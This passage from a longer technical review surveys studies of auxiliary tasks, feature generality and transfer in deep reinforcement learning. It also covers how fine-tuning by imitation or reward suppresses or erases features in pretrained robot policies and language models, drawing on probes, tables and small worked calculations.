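Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared a wider range of auxiliary tasks on one problem. In the classical Morris water maze, a mouse swims in cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform. In their simplified version, an agent with 12 lines of sight searches a square arena for an invisible target, with a poster on one wall as its only landmark. They trained ten agents for each auxiliary task, using small recurrent networks and PPO.

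The tasks fell into three groups:

| Type of task | Examples | Effect on navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a number | distance to the goal, angle from north | mostly none; predicting the angle from east helped |
| Predict a category | which wall the agent faces, which quarter of the arena it is in | slower at first, but usually better by the end |
| Earn a small extra reward | visiting new areas, being near the goal | visiting new areas helped early on only |

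Agents without auxiliary tasks often circled the arena until they hit the target. Agents that predicted categories mostly stopped circling and took more direct routes. The researchers suggest that the most useful auxiliary tasks are neither too easy nor too hard.

They also found that how closely an auxiliary task's gradient matched the direction of the reward gradient didn't predict whether the task helped, contrary to a popular theory. The similarity was close to zero for nearly all tasks. This makes sense if an auxiliary task can build features that training on the reward loss only later makes use of.

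Liu and Borisyuk mapped how each unit's activity varied with the agent's position and heading, much as neuroscientists do for place cells and head-direction cells in mice. Every prediction task strengthened the tuning to direction, but the extra rewards did not. Among the category tasks, predicting which quarter of the arena the agent was in produced the strongest tuning to place. Most of this tuning developed in the first third of training, before the agents' navigation stopped improving.

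These scores measure the tuning of single units rather than probe accuracy, so a network could encode position across many units and still score poorly. The maps also depend on where each agent goes. An agent that circles produces ring-shaped maps, so a better route can change the score even if the network encodes position equally well. Position and heading both help an agent find the platform, so the study shows how auxiliary tasks strengthen useful features but doesn't show how they add off-task ones.

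Agents trained with larger batches also navigated well without any auxiliary task, which suggests that the auxiliary tasks partly made up for noisy reward gradients. Agents trained to predict both the wall they faced and the quarter they were in developed about as much direction tuning as the best single-task networks for direction, and about as much place tuning as the best ones for place. They navigated slightly better than agents with either task alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

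## Whether general features help on later tasks

An auxiliary task can make more variables readable to a probe, speed up learning on the original task, or give an agent a head start on a new one. Any of these effects can occur without the others, so finding one does not establish the others.

Wang (2020), in *Emergent Representations in Reinforcement Learning and Their Properties*, tested whether general features help on later tasks using a fruit-collecting task called Picky Eater. A DQN agent walked through four rooms containing six red and six green fruits, earning 1 for each green fruit and losing 1 for each red one. Wang then froze the encoder, swapped the two rewards and trained a new value network. Both tasks require telling the colours apart, so one might expect the encoders whose features make colour easiest to read out to transfer best.

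General features did not help on later tasks. Encoders that had also learned to reconstruct the image or predict fruit colours did better on a linear probe for the colour of one fruit but transferred poorly. An encoder trained to predict its own next features did unusually badly on the colour probe but was among the best at transfer. The new value network was nonlinear, so it may have used colour information that the linear probe missed. Another encoder that transferred well had trained on the reversed reward as its auxiliary task, so its success is less surprising.

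Wang found closer agreement in a simple maze, where the encoders from which a probe could best read the agent's position also transferred best to a distant goal. But the encoder trained on reconstruction did worse on the position probe than one trained with no auxiliary task, even though a decoder could redraw the whole image, including the agent, from the reconstruction encoder's features.

### One maze, 173 goals

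Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger version of the maze experiment in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent saw a 15-by-15 image that showed its position but not the goal, and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They trained DQN agents on one goal, then froze each encoder, attached a new value network and trained that network for 100,000 steps on each of the maze's 173 possible goals, including the original.

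This is a direct test of generality, because squares that an encoder can safely merge for one goal may need different moves for another.

The study compared nine training conditions (eight auxiliary tasks and none) and three designs for the encoder's last layer. Two designs used ReLU units, one with 32 units and one with 640. The third used a fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which sorts each of 32 values into 20 bins, producing 640 mostly inactive features. Three extra FTA settings brought the total to 30 kinds of agent. Each kind was run five times, giving 150 encoders and 25,950 pairs of encoder and goal.

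*Feature Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Miahi, 2022), a related thesis, reports 28,545 pairs. The count differs because the thesis includes one more auxiliary task, which adds three kinds of agent and 15 encoders.

The table gives Miahi's figures for total reward during learning, averaged over all the goals. A score of 1 matches the total reward of an agent that learned each goal from scratch with the same type of last layer and value network.

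| Last layer | Value network | No auxiliary task | Best auxiliary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 32 units | nonlinear | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| FTA | nonlinear | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| ReLU, 32 units | linear | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| FTA | linear | 0.93 | 1.19 |

An ordinary DQN encoder was therefore worse than no pretraining, even in a maze whose walls never changed. The choice of last layer mattered as much as the choice of auxiliary task. Wang and colleagues conclude that transfer was not possible with a linear value network. The apparent exception, the 1.19 in the last row, is relative to FTA agents that learned from scratch with a linear value network, which did poorly. The pretrained FTA agents still earned less than ReLU agents that started from scratch.

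### Similar goals and distant ones

The researchers ranked the goals by similarity to the training goal. For each goal, they calculated how often the best policy visits each square from each starting point, then compared these visits with those for the training goal. Goals close to the training goal along the maze's paths ranked as most similar.

Many ReLU encoders helped the agent more than FTA encoders did on dozens of the most similar goals. On less similar goals, their performance dropped sharply, in some cases almost to the level of an agent whose value network received the raw image. FTA encoders performed about equally well however similar the goal was. Averaging over all goals would hide this difference, and testing on only one similar goal would have favoured the encoders that generalised worst.

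No auxiliary task was best in every design:

- Learning to reach five other goals, at the corners and centre of the maze, helped the small ReLU encoders most but made FTA encoders worse. It also gave the encoder practice at tasks very like the later ones.
- Predicting the encoder's own future features was among the best tasks with FTA and among the worst with 32 ReLU units. Miahi found that with 640 ReLU units it did about as well as no auxiliary task, and suggests that the smaller layer could not capture such a complex target.
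- A contrastive task that matched observations a few steps apart worked well with ReLU, but shifting the images at random worked about as well without the contrastive loss.
- Reconstructing the image and predicting the next reward were generally not useful.

Wang and colleagues conclude that no auxiliary task made ReLU encoders transfer to distant goals, but Miahi reports that the five-goal task and the contrastive task gave high performance on every goal, including the distant ones.

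### Properties of the encoders that transferred

The researchers also measured six properties of each encoder, to see which ones went with good transfer.

| Property | An encoder scores high if… | Encoders that transferred best |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | values change slowly as the features change | high |
| Dynamics awareness | successive states have more similar features than random pairs do | medium to high |
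| Diversity | states with similar values still have different features | medium |
| Orthogonality | different states have feature vectors at right angles | medium |
| Sparsity | most features are zero for any one state | medium |
| Non-interference | learning about one state does little damage to estimates for others | high, but so did nearly all encoders |

Diversity comes closest to measuring whether an encoder keeps distinctions beyond its task. For each pair of states, let $d_v$ be the difference in value and $d_s$ the distance between feature vectors, each divided by its maximum over all pairs. Then

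$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \text{mean}\left[\min\left(\frac{d_v}{d_s + 0.01},\, 1\right)\right].$$

A pair with $d_v = 0.1$ and $d_s = 0.5$ contributes about 0.8. If the encoder had placed the two states 0.1 apart, the pair would contribute 0.09.

Among ReLU encoders, low diversity was associated with poor transfer. All FTA encoders had higher diversity than any ReLU encoder, which may be why they transferred more reliably. But the best FTA encoders had some of the lowest diversity in their group, so higher diversity did not always mean better transfer. Similarly, Miahi found that performance fell when complexity reduction was near its maximum, probably because those encoders had made the value function for the training goal too easy to compute and had overfitted to it.

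These are correlations, and ReLU encoders with nearly the same score on a property could transfer very differently. None of the properties shows which variables an encoder kept.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the test on three Atari games with several modes, which introduce changes such as faster traffic or trucks instead of cars. They trained Rainbow on the default mode for 200 million frames, froze its convolutional layers and trained a new value network on each other mode for 10 million frames. Agents with these pretrained layers generally outperformed agents trained from scratch, and agents with frozen random layers usually failed to learn. Modes of one game share most of their objects and rules, which may explain why these results are clearer than those for DQN and PPO agents that moved between different games.

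Training lowered dynamics awareness in two of the three games, though it was fairly high in the best maze encoders. Some of these properties may therefore predict transfer only in certain environments.

### Probes as a forecast of later scores

Testing a frozen encoder by training a new agent on it is slow, and results vary from run to run. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* tests whether linear probes can evaluate encoders with less compute. The researchers pretrained encoders on 1.5 million recorded frames per game, using nine combinations of network and objective. One probe predicted whether a reward occurred in a given state, and the other predicted the action that a fully trained DQN would take. They then trained a Rainbow agent on each frozen encoder for 100,000 steps in nine Atari games, with ten runs per game.

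The reward probe ranked the encoders well. The published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.93 between its accuracy and the agents' interquartile mean score, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of runs. For the expert-action probe, the paper reports weaker correlations of 0.57 with the median score and 0.39 with the interquartile mean. (Recalculating these from the published table gives 0.63 and 0.53, which still leaves the reward probe well ahead.)

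On the same type of chip, a probe took 10 minutes and a reinforcement-learning run took 8 to 12 hours, which is 48 to 72 times as long. With ten runs per encoder, the time saving reaches 600-fold, the maximum the paper gives.

A later study, *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), supports the ranking. It reports both probe scores for 11 pretraining methods on 26 Atari games. In its data, the rank correlation with later scores is 0.95 for the reward probe and 0.89 for the action probe. The two studies used the same collection of recorded play, so they are not fully independent. Still, the action probe's weakness in the first study may have been due to the small number of encoders.

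Both probes target information that the later task needs, since the agent will have to predict rewards and choose good actions in the same game. Their success does not show that encoders generally do better when probes can read more variables from them. In Picky Eater, the colour probe also targeted something the later task needed, but it ranked the encoders badly. The reward probe is uninformative if rewarded states look so different from others that even random features separate them, because all encoders then get similar scores.

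### More images, less readable puzzles

De Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, made a task visually harder without changing how to solve it. The agent rearranges eight tiles on a 3-by-3 grid to restore a picture. Each training run has a fixed pool of pictures, and each episode uses one at random. The best move depends only on how the tiles are arranged, so once the agent has identified the arrangement, the picture is irrelevant to the task.

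The researchers froze encoders from trained agents and fitted probes to predict the arrangement. Across methods and pool sizes, higher probe accuracy correlated with fewer training steps (−0.81). The table gives some examples for the actor-critic method SAC, alone and with an auxiliary objective of self-prediction (SPR) or image reconstruction (VAE).

| Agent | Pictures in pool | Probe accuracy | Million steps to 80% success |
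|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1 | 100% | 0.33 |
| SAC | 5 | 97.63% | 0.91 |
| SAC + SPR | 5 | 94.31% | 3.68 |
| SAC + VAE | 5 | 78.21% | 5.30 |
| SAC + SPR | 10 | 75.48% | not reached in 10 |

Part of the correlation arises because larger pools make the puzzle harder to read and the task slower to learn. The three agents with five pictures are better evidence of a link, since they faced the same difficulty and still ranked in the same order on both measures. But the encoders came from the end of training, so an agent that learned badly for some other reason could also have ended up with a worse encoder.

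Most auxiliary objectives slowed learning on this puzzle. With ten pictures, SAC needed 2.03 million steps on its own, 5.24 million with the contrastive method CURL and 0.82 million with simple data augmentation. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that self-prediction and similar objectives encourage features to change smoothly, which doesn't suit a puzzle where one move changes the image abruptly. They used mostly standard settings, so more tuning might have helped.

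### How extra features can do harm

The case against general features is that an agent can learn to rely on them. Suppose the encoder at the fruit stall keeps tray colour, and only two training examples have red trays. There is a 50 percent chance that both call for the same action. If they do, the head could learn to pass on everything on a red tray, which would lose no reward in training but would lose reward later. With ten red-tray examples, the chance that all call for the same action is only 0.2 percent. If the encoder discards colour, the head cannot make this mistake.

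The risk grows with the number of extra features. If an encoder keeps 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no variables and the agent trains on ten examples, the chance that at least one variable predicts the best action perfectly is 86 percent. With 20 examples, it falls to about 0.2 percent. Real training sets are much larger, but consecutive frames are so similar that a million from a few levels may provide only a few independent examples. Information about the level in an actor's features can therefore be a warning sign. The agent that kept task-irrelevant colours in its input is a simple example of this failure, since it performed almost perfectly in training but not in the test.

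The sliding-puzzle results are consistent with this argument. Agents that solved nearly every training puzzle had success rates close to zero on new pictures, even after training on as many as 100 pictures. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the agents had probably memorised the pictures. Agents trained on more pictures also tended to do worse on altered versions of them. For example, SPR's success rate fell from 65 percent with one training picture to 7 percent with ten. In CoinRun, by contrast, adding training levels improved success on new ones, but those experiments used up to 100,000 levels. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, failed to learn a useful policy when de Oliveira and colleagues trained it on pools of 10,000 to 20,000 pictures.

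Extra features can also use up capacity, as the wall screen did in the two-room house. A higher feature rank can accompany either better or worse scores. Lee and colleagues trained encoders to predict future features and penalised correlations between features, which spreads the activations over more directions. The penalty raised the feature rank from 156 to 421 out of 512 and the later Atari score from 0.189 to 0.451, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales features using the other examples in each batch, raised the rank to 500 but lowered the score to 0.264.

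### What they save when the reward changes

The counterargument is that recovering a discarded distinction takes a lot of training, because it requires further training of the encoder as well as a new head. Suppose that keeping the distinction adds 100,000 steps to the original training and relearning it would take a million. Keeping it then saves steps on average if the chance of needing it is above 10 percent. The calculation depends on how likely different later tasks are, which is also why Wang and colleagues' encoders looked good or bad depending on the distance to the new goal.

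How the agent learns the new task also matters. The table shows Lee and colleagues' results after 100,000 steps on Atari, on the same scale.

| Encoder | Treatment during later learning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | – | 0.161 |
| Pretrained | frozen | 0.451 |
| Pretrained | trained further | 0.366 |
| Pretrained | trained further, with the policy layers reset periodically | 0.601 |

Testing only ordinary further training would have made the encoder seem less useful than it was. Lee and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network adapts so quickly that it overfits to its first experiences, and that resetting the policy layers counteracts this. Freezing the encoder tests what the features alone can support, but the best result came from letting the features change.

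Pretraining also requires data that these scores don't account for, in this case 1.5 million frames of recorded play for each game. It is more worthwhile if one encoder serves many later tasks. The two sides of the argument are partly compatible, because the harm comes from a head that uses an irrelevant feature. Varied data, or gates like those Senapati and Hanna trained, can keep a head from using a feature that the encoder retains for later tasks.

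### Training on 200 tasks

An agent that trains on many tasks needs to make more distinctions from the start. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied MR.Q on 200 tasks, including walking, handling objects, navigation and arcade games. MR.Q is an off-policy actor-critic agent whose encoder also learns to predict its own next features, the reward and whether the episode will end. They compared it with Newt, an agent that uses similar predictions to plan ahead.

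MR.Q learned faster on the 200 tasks, though the two agents finished with similar scores. The researchers then trained each agent further on 28 new tasks, one at a time.

| Further training steps | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

MR.Q finished ahead of Newt on 17 of the 28 tasks. Obando-Ceron and colleagues attribute its advantage to better representations, but in one of their own controls, an agent with no encoder matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks where they compared them. That agent received the raw state and a numerical version of the task's instructions. Some of MR.Q's lead over Newt may therefore come from the rest of the learning algorithm. MR.Q did better than the agent without an encoder in three of the four groups and about as well in the other, which is more direct evidence that the encoder helped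 on the training tasks. On the unseen tasks, they compared MR.Q only with Newt and not with an agent that learned from scratch, so how much relearning the shared encoder saved is unknown.

The study also measured how many dimensions the features occupied. In one group of 12 tasks, 89 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in MR.Q's features, compared with 21 for the agent without an encoder. In a group of six tasks, the figures were 66 and 15. MR.Q also had fewer inactive units, especially in its critic. Because the other agent's features were its full input, neither measure shows that MR.Q represented more variables. The additional dimensions reflect a different arrangement of that information, which may have made it easier for the actor and critic to use.

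## What happens when a pretrained model is tuned on a narrow task

An image encoder or language model trained on broad data represents many features that a later, narrower task doesn't need. Tuning the model on that task can preserve such a feature, leave it in the activations but end its influence on behaviour, or erase it from the activations.

The recycling-belt policy, for example, might start from an encoder that separates cans from bottles. During tuning, the policy could stop using this distinction but still represent it, or it could lose the distinction altogether.

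The effect may depend on the kind of tuning. Reward tuning samples the model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Imitation tuning, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in language models, makes recorded examples more likely. If two answers are equally good, they get the same reward, but imitation tuning still makes the demonstrator's answer more likely. Many robot policies learn by imitation, so findings about them may not apply to policies trained by reward.

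### Early layers and late layers

In *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, Arnold and Sha (2023) examined reward-tuned encoders layer by layer. The simplest of their several environments was MSR Jump, a game in which the agent moves right and must jump when it is exactly 14 pixels from an obstacle. They trained an encoder with PPO on 70 obstacle positions, then trained new heads on 70 other positions.

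Agents with a frozen encoder did worse than agents trained from scratch. Yet a linear model could predict the distance to the obstacle from the frozen features with a mean squared error below one pixel, and the best action with 100 percent accuracy. PPO didn't learn to use this information in the training it had.

Tuning the encoder solved this problem, apparently by rearranging the features. For each state, Arnold and Sha found the five states with the most similar features and checked how many needed the same action as the original state. The share was 83.0 percent with random weights, 91.4 percent with the frozen encoder, and 98.8 percent after tuning.

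Linear probes for action-values, fitted to every layer, had about the same error in the early layers before and after tuning. The tuned encoder had lower error only in later layers. Freezing the early layers and tuning the rest worked at least as well as tuning everything, and much better in Habitat, a simulator of real homes. The encoder there was pretrained on ImageNet, and the best learning rate for tuning all of it was so low that the encoder barely changed.

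When a pretrained model is tuned on a narrow task, its early layers can stay as they are while later ones specialise. Arnold and Sha suspect that if the early layers do change, reward tuning damages their general features. Their layer-by-layer probes can't confirm this, because they tested for action-values in the new task, not for features that other tasks would need.

### Signs of success in policies that only imitate

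A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It usually starts from a pretrained vision-language model and learns to copy demonstrations. This training doesn't require it to estimate whether an attempt will succeed.

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* used linear probes to test for that information in 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tabletop tasks. The probes' target was $0.99^k$ in a successful attempt, where $k$ is the number of steps left, and 0 throughout a failed one. The table shows how well the probes predicted this target on tasks left out of their training data, using the best layer of each model.

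| Frozen features | $R^2$ on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Pi0.5 (VLA) | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA (VLA) | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (general image encoder) | 0.51 |
| CLIP (general image and text encoder) | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.39 |
| The robot's readings of its own position | 0.11 |
| Pi0 (VLA) | 0.07 |

Probes on Pi0.5 picked the state with the higher target in about 92 percent of the pairs matched for task and timestep, compared with 50 percent when the labels were shuffled.

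Without any robot training, DINOv2 and CLIP did almost as well as the best VLAs. Much of the signal probably comes from general visual features that encode, for instance, where the plate is. The results are better evidence that such features can survive imitation learning than that imitation learning creates a representation of progress. Pi0 is an exception, scoring far below a random projection. The paper suggests that Pi0's features have become too specialised for producing actions, but doesn't test this.

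The researchers also used the probe to choose actions. Pi0.5 proposed 16 short sequences of movements, a simulator tried each one, and a selection rule picked the best. On a plate-pushing task, success rose from 26.7 percent with the policy's default choice to 44.3 percent, compared with 33.7 percent when one of the 16 was picked at random. But the selection rule also used the simulator's reward and ranked any sequence that completed the task above the rest, so the probe may account for only part of the improvement. On a drawer-opening task, the method made almost no difference.

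### Instructions that are encoded but not followed

A policy can also keep a feature that matters but fail to act on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied four robot policies tuned by imitation: two VLAs and two models that also learn to predict video. In many robot datasets, each scene always comes with the same target object, so a policy can copy the demonstrations using the scene alone.

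The researchers kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, the policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5 to 13 percent. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real robots.

Yet linear probes on the two VLAs identified the newly named object almost perfectly both before and after tuning, so tuning had not erased the target's identity from those activations. The probes are a weak test of understanding, though, because they use activations at the positions of the instruction's words, which include the object's name. The policies also needed a sensible instruction. When a random sentence replaced it, Pi0.5's success at the original task fell from 98 to 65 percent in this set of scenes, and to 12 percent in another set where the goal varied.

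Tuning changed which variable dominated the features. Jiang and colleagues split the VLAs' activations into 12 components and measured how much of the variation in each depended only on the scene or only on the target. From the second layer onward, every component shifted towards the scene. The scene made the instruction look redundant, much as the agent's location made the key variable look redundant in Key2Door's policy confounding. The study didn't edit the activations, so it doesn't show that this shift caused the failures.

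### Forgetting that familiar tests miss

*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* studies imitation tuning on a sequence of tasks. Pi0 learned four sets of ten tasks, one task at a time. Half of each training batch came from stored examples of earlier tasks, to prevent forgetting.

In familiar scenes, success on earlier tasks changed by less than 4 percentage points on average in every set. The researchers then tested the same tasks with different lighting, camera angles, backgrounds, object layouts, wording, sensor noise or starting positions for the robot. Success in these altered scenes was lower from the start, and it fell by a further 16 to 48 points on average as Pi0 learned more tasks. On many tasks it dropped almost to zero after Pi0 had learned one or two more.

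Three versions of a linear probe tested whether Pi0 had lost information about the position of the object the robot was handling. The first was fitted and tested on familiar scenes, the second was fitted on familiar scenes and tested on altered ones, and the third was fitted and tested on altered scenes. The second probe did worst in 92.9 percent of comparisons. Its median $R^2$ was −1.32 on the combined image and language features, which is worse than always guessing the average position. Refitting the probe on altered scenes recovered much of the lost accuracy.

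The position was therefore still partly decodable in altered scenes, but in a different form from the one the probe had learned on familiar scenes. This mismatch could also prevent the action layers from using the position. However, these probe results don't show that the mismatch grew as performance fell, and they come from one model and one training run per set of tasks.

The image encoder's features changed only slightly more in altered scenes than in familiar ones. This difference was largest in the part of the model that produces actions, even though training could change every weight in the image encoder and was restricted elsewhere. This fits Arnold and Sha's finding that most specialisation happens in later layers.

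### Fast suppression and slow drift

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated hiding from erasing in an artificial language. Its sentences come from a hierarchy of hidden symbols. Each symbol expands into one of several equivalent pairs of lower-level symbols, and four levels of expansion produce a string of 16 visible symbols. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible expansions. They trained a small language model on all six, then tuned it by supervised learning on text that used only three.

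The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share of its output fell from one half to nearly zero at every level. But it could still interpret a deleted expansion in its input and use it to predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

The study uses a linear probe to test whether the network still represents the expansions as equivalent. Suppose a hidden symbol can appear as "ka", which tuning keeps, or as "mo", which it deletes. The researchers train the probe to identify the hidden symbol in sentences that contain only kept expansions. They then replace "ka" with "mo", leave the rest of the text unchanged, and apply the same probe. Since the probe was not trained on "mo", it can succeed only if the network represents "mo" in the same way as "ka". The probe's accuracy stayed close to 100 percent long after the model had stopped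 writing "mo", and later fell.

This probe's accuracy could fall even if the information hasn't been erased, because the information could remain in a form that only a refitted probe can decode, as in the altered robot scenes. The evidence for erasure is stronger here because the model's predictions from deleted expansions got worse at about the same time.

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random noise in the training updates. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. If the directions are random, many updates cancel out and the distance is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a fixed distance then takes a time proportional to

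$$\frac{1}{\eta} \text{ for consistent updates, and } \frac{1}{\eta^2} \text{ for random ones.}$$

Tripling the learning rate should make suppression 3 times as fast and erasure 9 times as fast. Experiments at three learning rates agreed with both predictions. The researchers also changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down outputs that were already very unlikely. The features still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not causing the decay.

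Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of the feature, while strong weight decay made it happen sooner. None of these treatments changed the speed of suppression much. A feature that receives no consistent gradient can therefore survive for a long time, but noise may eventually remove it even without weight decay.

Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French and then tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, and its features for French deteriorated only after that. Code-writing models with up to 1.5 billion parameters showed this pattern only in some cases. All these experiments used supervised tuning, and they leave reward tuning to future work.

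### Why reward tuning may forget less

Several recent studies directly compare tuning by reward with tuning by imitation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tuned the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and tuned OpenVLA to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with each method. For reward tuning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Among models that did equally well on the new task, the reward-tuned ones kept more of their earlier abilities. Their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed, while those of imitation-tuned models fell substantially.

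The proposed explanation is that reward tuning changes the model's outputs less. The researchers measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the tuned one $\pi$, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the task is to name any even digit when shown an even one, and the original model answers "4" with probability 0.4, "8" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit otherwise. Reward tuning can double the probabilities of both correct answers, to 0.8 and 0.2. Imitating a teacher who always answers "8" raises the probability of that answer to 1. Both tuned models always answer correctly, but the divergence of the tuned model from the original, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is 1 bit after reward tuning and 3.3 bits after imitation.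 Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ among all perfect policies.

They tested the explanation in several ways:

- In a small network trained on a similar odd-or-even task, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, whichever method they used. Divergence in the other direction gave 0.93. In the language models, the first measure gave 0.71.
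- When they chose the teacher's labels to minimise the divergence, imitation caused even less forgetting than reward tuning.
- On the science questions, a method that imitated only the model's own correct answers behaved like reward tuning. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took its examples from elsewhere, behaved like ordinary imitation. The important factor was therefore training on the model's own outputs.

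The size of the change in the hidden activations was a much poorer predictor of forgetting, with an $R^2$ of 0.52 to 0.55. Features may still matter to forgetting, because a large shift in activations can leave every variable decodable and a small one can remove the variable that an old task needs. The study measured forgetting by test scores, so it doesn't show whether imitation erased more features or only suppressed more behaviour.

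*Retaining by Doing* (2025) complicates the KL explanation. It also found that reward tuning causes less forgetting, and that imitating answers produced during reward tuning reduces forgetting. But the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tuned the same Qwen model on science questions, then searched for the attention heads (units that move information between words) that most affected its answers to chemistry questions. The reward-tuned model still relied on about 68 percent of the original heads, and the imitation-tuned model on 52 percent. The reward-tuned model also forgot less, even though its outputs had diverged more.

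The search selected about half of all heads in each model, so random selections of the same size would overlap with the original set by 51 percent after reward tuning and 46 percent after imitation. Compared with these baselines, the observed overlaps indicate that reward tuning preserved some of the original mechanism and imitation preserved very little. However, the reward-tuned model had first gone through imitation tuning, so the study compares imitation alone with imitation followed by reward tuning.

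Imitation can cause forgetting even when no feature changes. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove this for a linear model with fixed features. There are two possible meanings for an answer, each with $M$ equally good wordings. A reward depends only on the meaning, so if the model starts with no preference among wordings, exact reward tuning never creates one. Imitation copies the teacher's preferences. The first average step moves the weights for wording $a$, apart from the direction that determines the right answer, by

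$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho(a) - \frac{1}{M}\right)\mu,$$

where $\rho(a)$ is how often the teacher uses that wording for its meaning and $\mu$ is the average input on the new task. If the teacher nearly always uses one word for "yes" but varies the word for "no", the favourite "yes" word can end up with the highest score on inputs where the answer is "no". The model then makes mistakes on an old task that it used to get entirely right, although every example from the teacher was correct.

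### Telling an erased feature from a disconnected one

A drop in performance can't show whether a model has lost a feature. In Allchin's experiments, for example, two copies of a language model collapsed in task performance after reward tuning, but probes could still read the hidden state from both. Finding out what happened to a feature takes several tests, because each one misses something different.

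A researcher can start by applying a probe fitted before tuning to the tuned network. If the probe still works, the feature has survived in its old form. If it fails, the researcher can fit a new probe to the tuned activations. Success would mean that the feature moved, as in the altered robot scenes. Failure at every layer, even with nonlinear probes, would suggest that tuning erased the feature. Varying the input also helps, since changing only the format of a prompt altered how Qwen's features grouped places in a maze.

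Brief retraining tests whether the network can use the feature again. Training only a new head is a cleaner test because the encoder can't relearn anything. If the whole network is retrained, the researcher needs to compare it with one that starts from random weights. Luo and colleagues made this comparison for the deleted expansions. After suppression but before the features decayed, the model relearned the upper three levels of the language faster than a new network learned them. Once the features had decayed, most of this advantage was gone.

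Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure. Relearning times began to rise while the probe was still almost perfect, because the model first had to undo increasingly strong suppression. At the lowest level, the model always learned more slowly than a new network.

Retraining can also reveal differences between models with the same score. Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints of the language model OLMo that both solved 3.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reward tuning, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other reached 55 percent. They also tried assigning rewards at random, to avoid teaching the answers. Some later checkpoints still improved greatly, which suggests that they already had unused abilities. The best-run results need caution because picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers.

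Researchers can edit activations to test whether a feature is still connected to behaviour. In one of Jiang and colleagues' policies, a researcher could strengthen the activation pattern for the newly named object and see whether the arm changed direction more often than after a random edit of the same size. If it did, the later layers could still respond to the feature, but its normal signal would be too weak. If it didn't, and a probe could still read the object's name, the connection would probably be broken. For a feature that no probe can find, the researcher could copy in activations from the network before tuning. If that restored the old behaviour, the later layers could still use the feature, but the layers that used to compute it would no longer do so.
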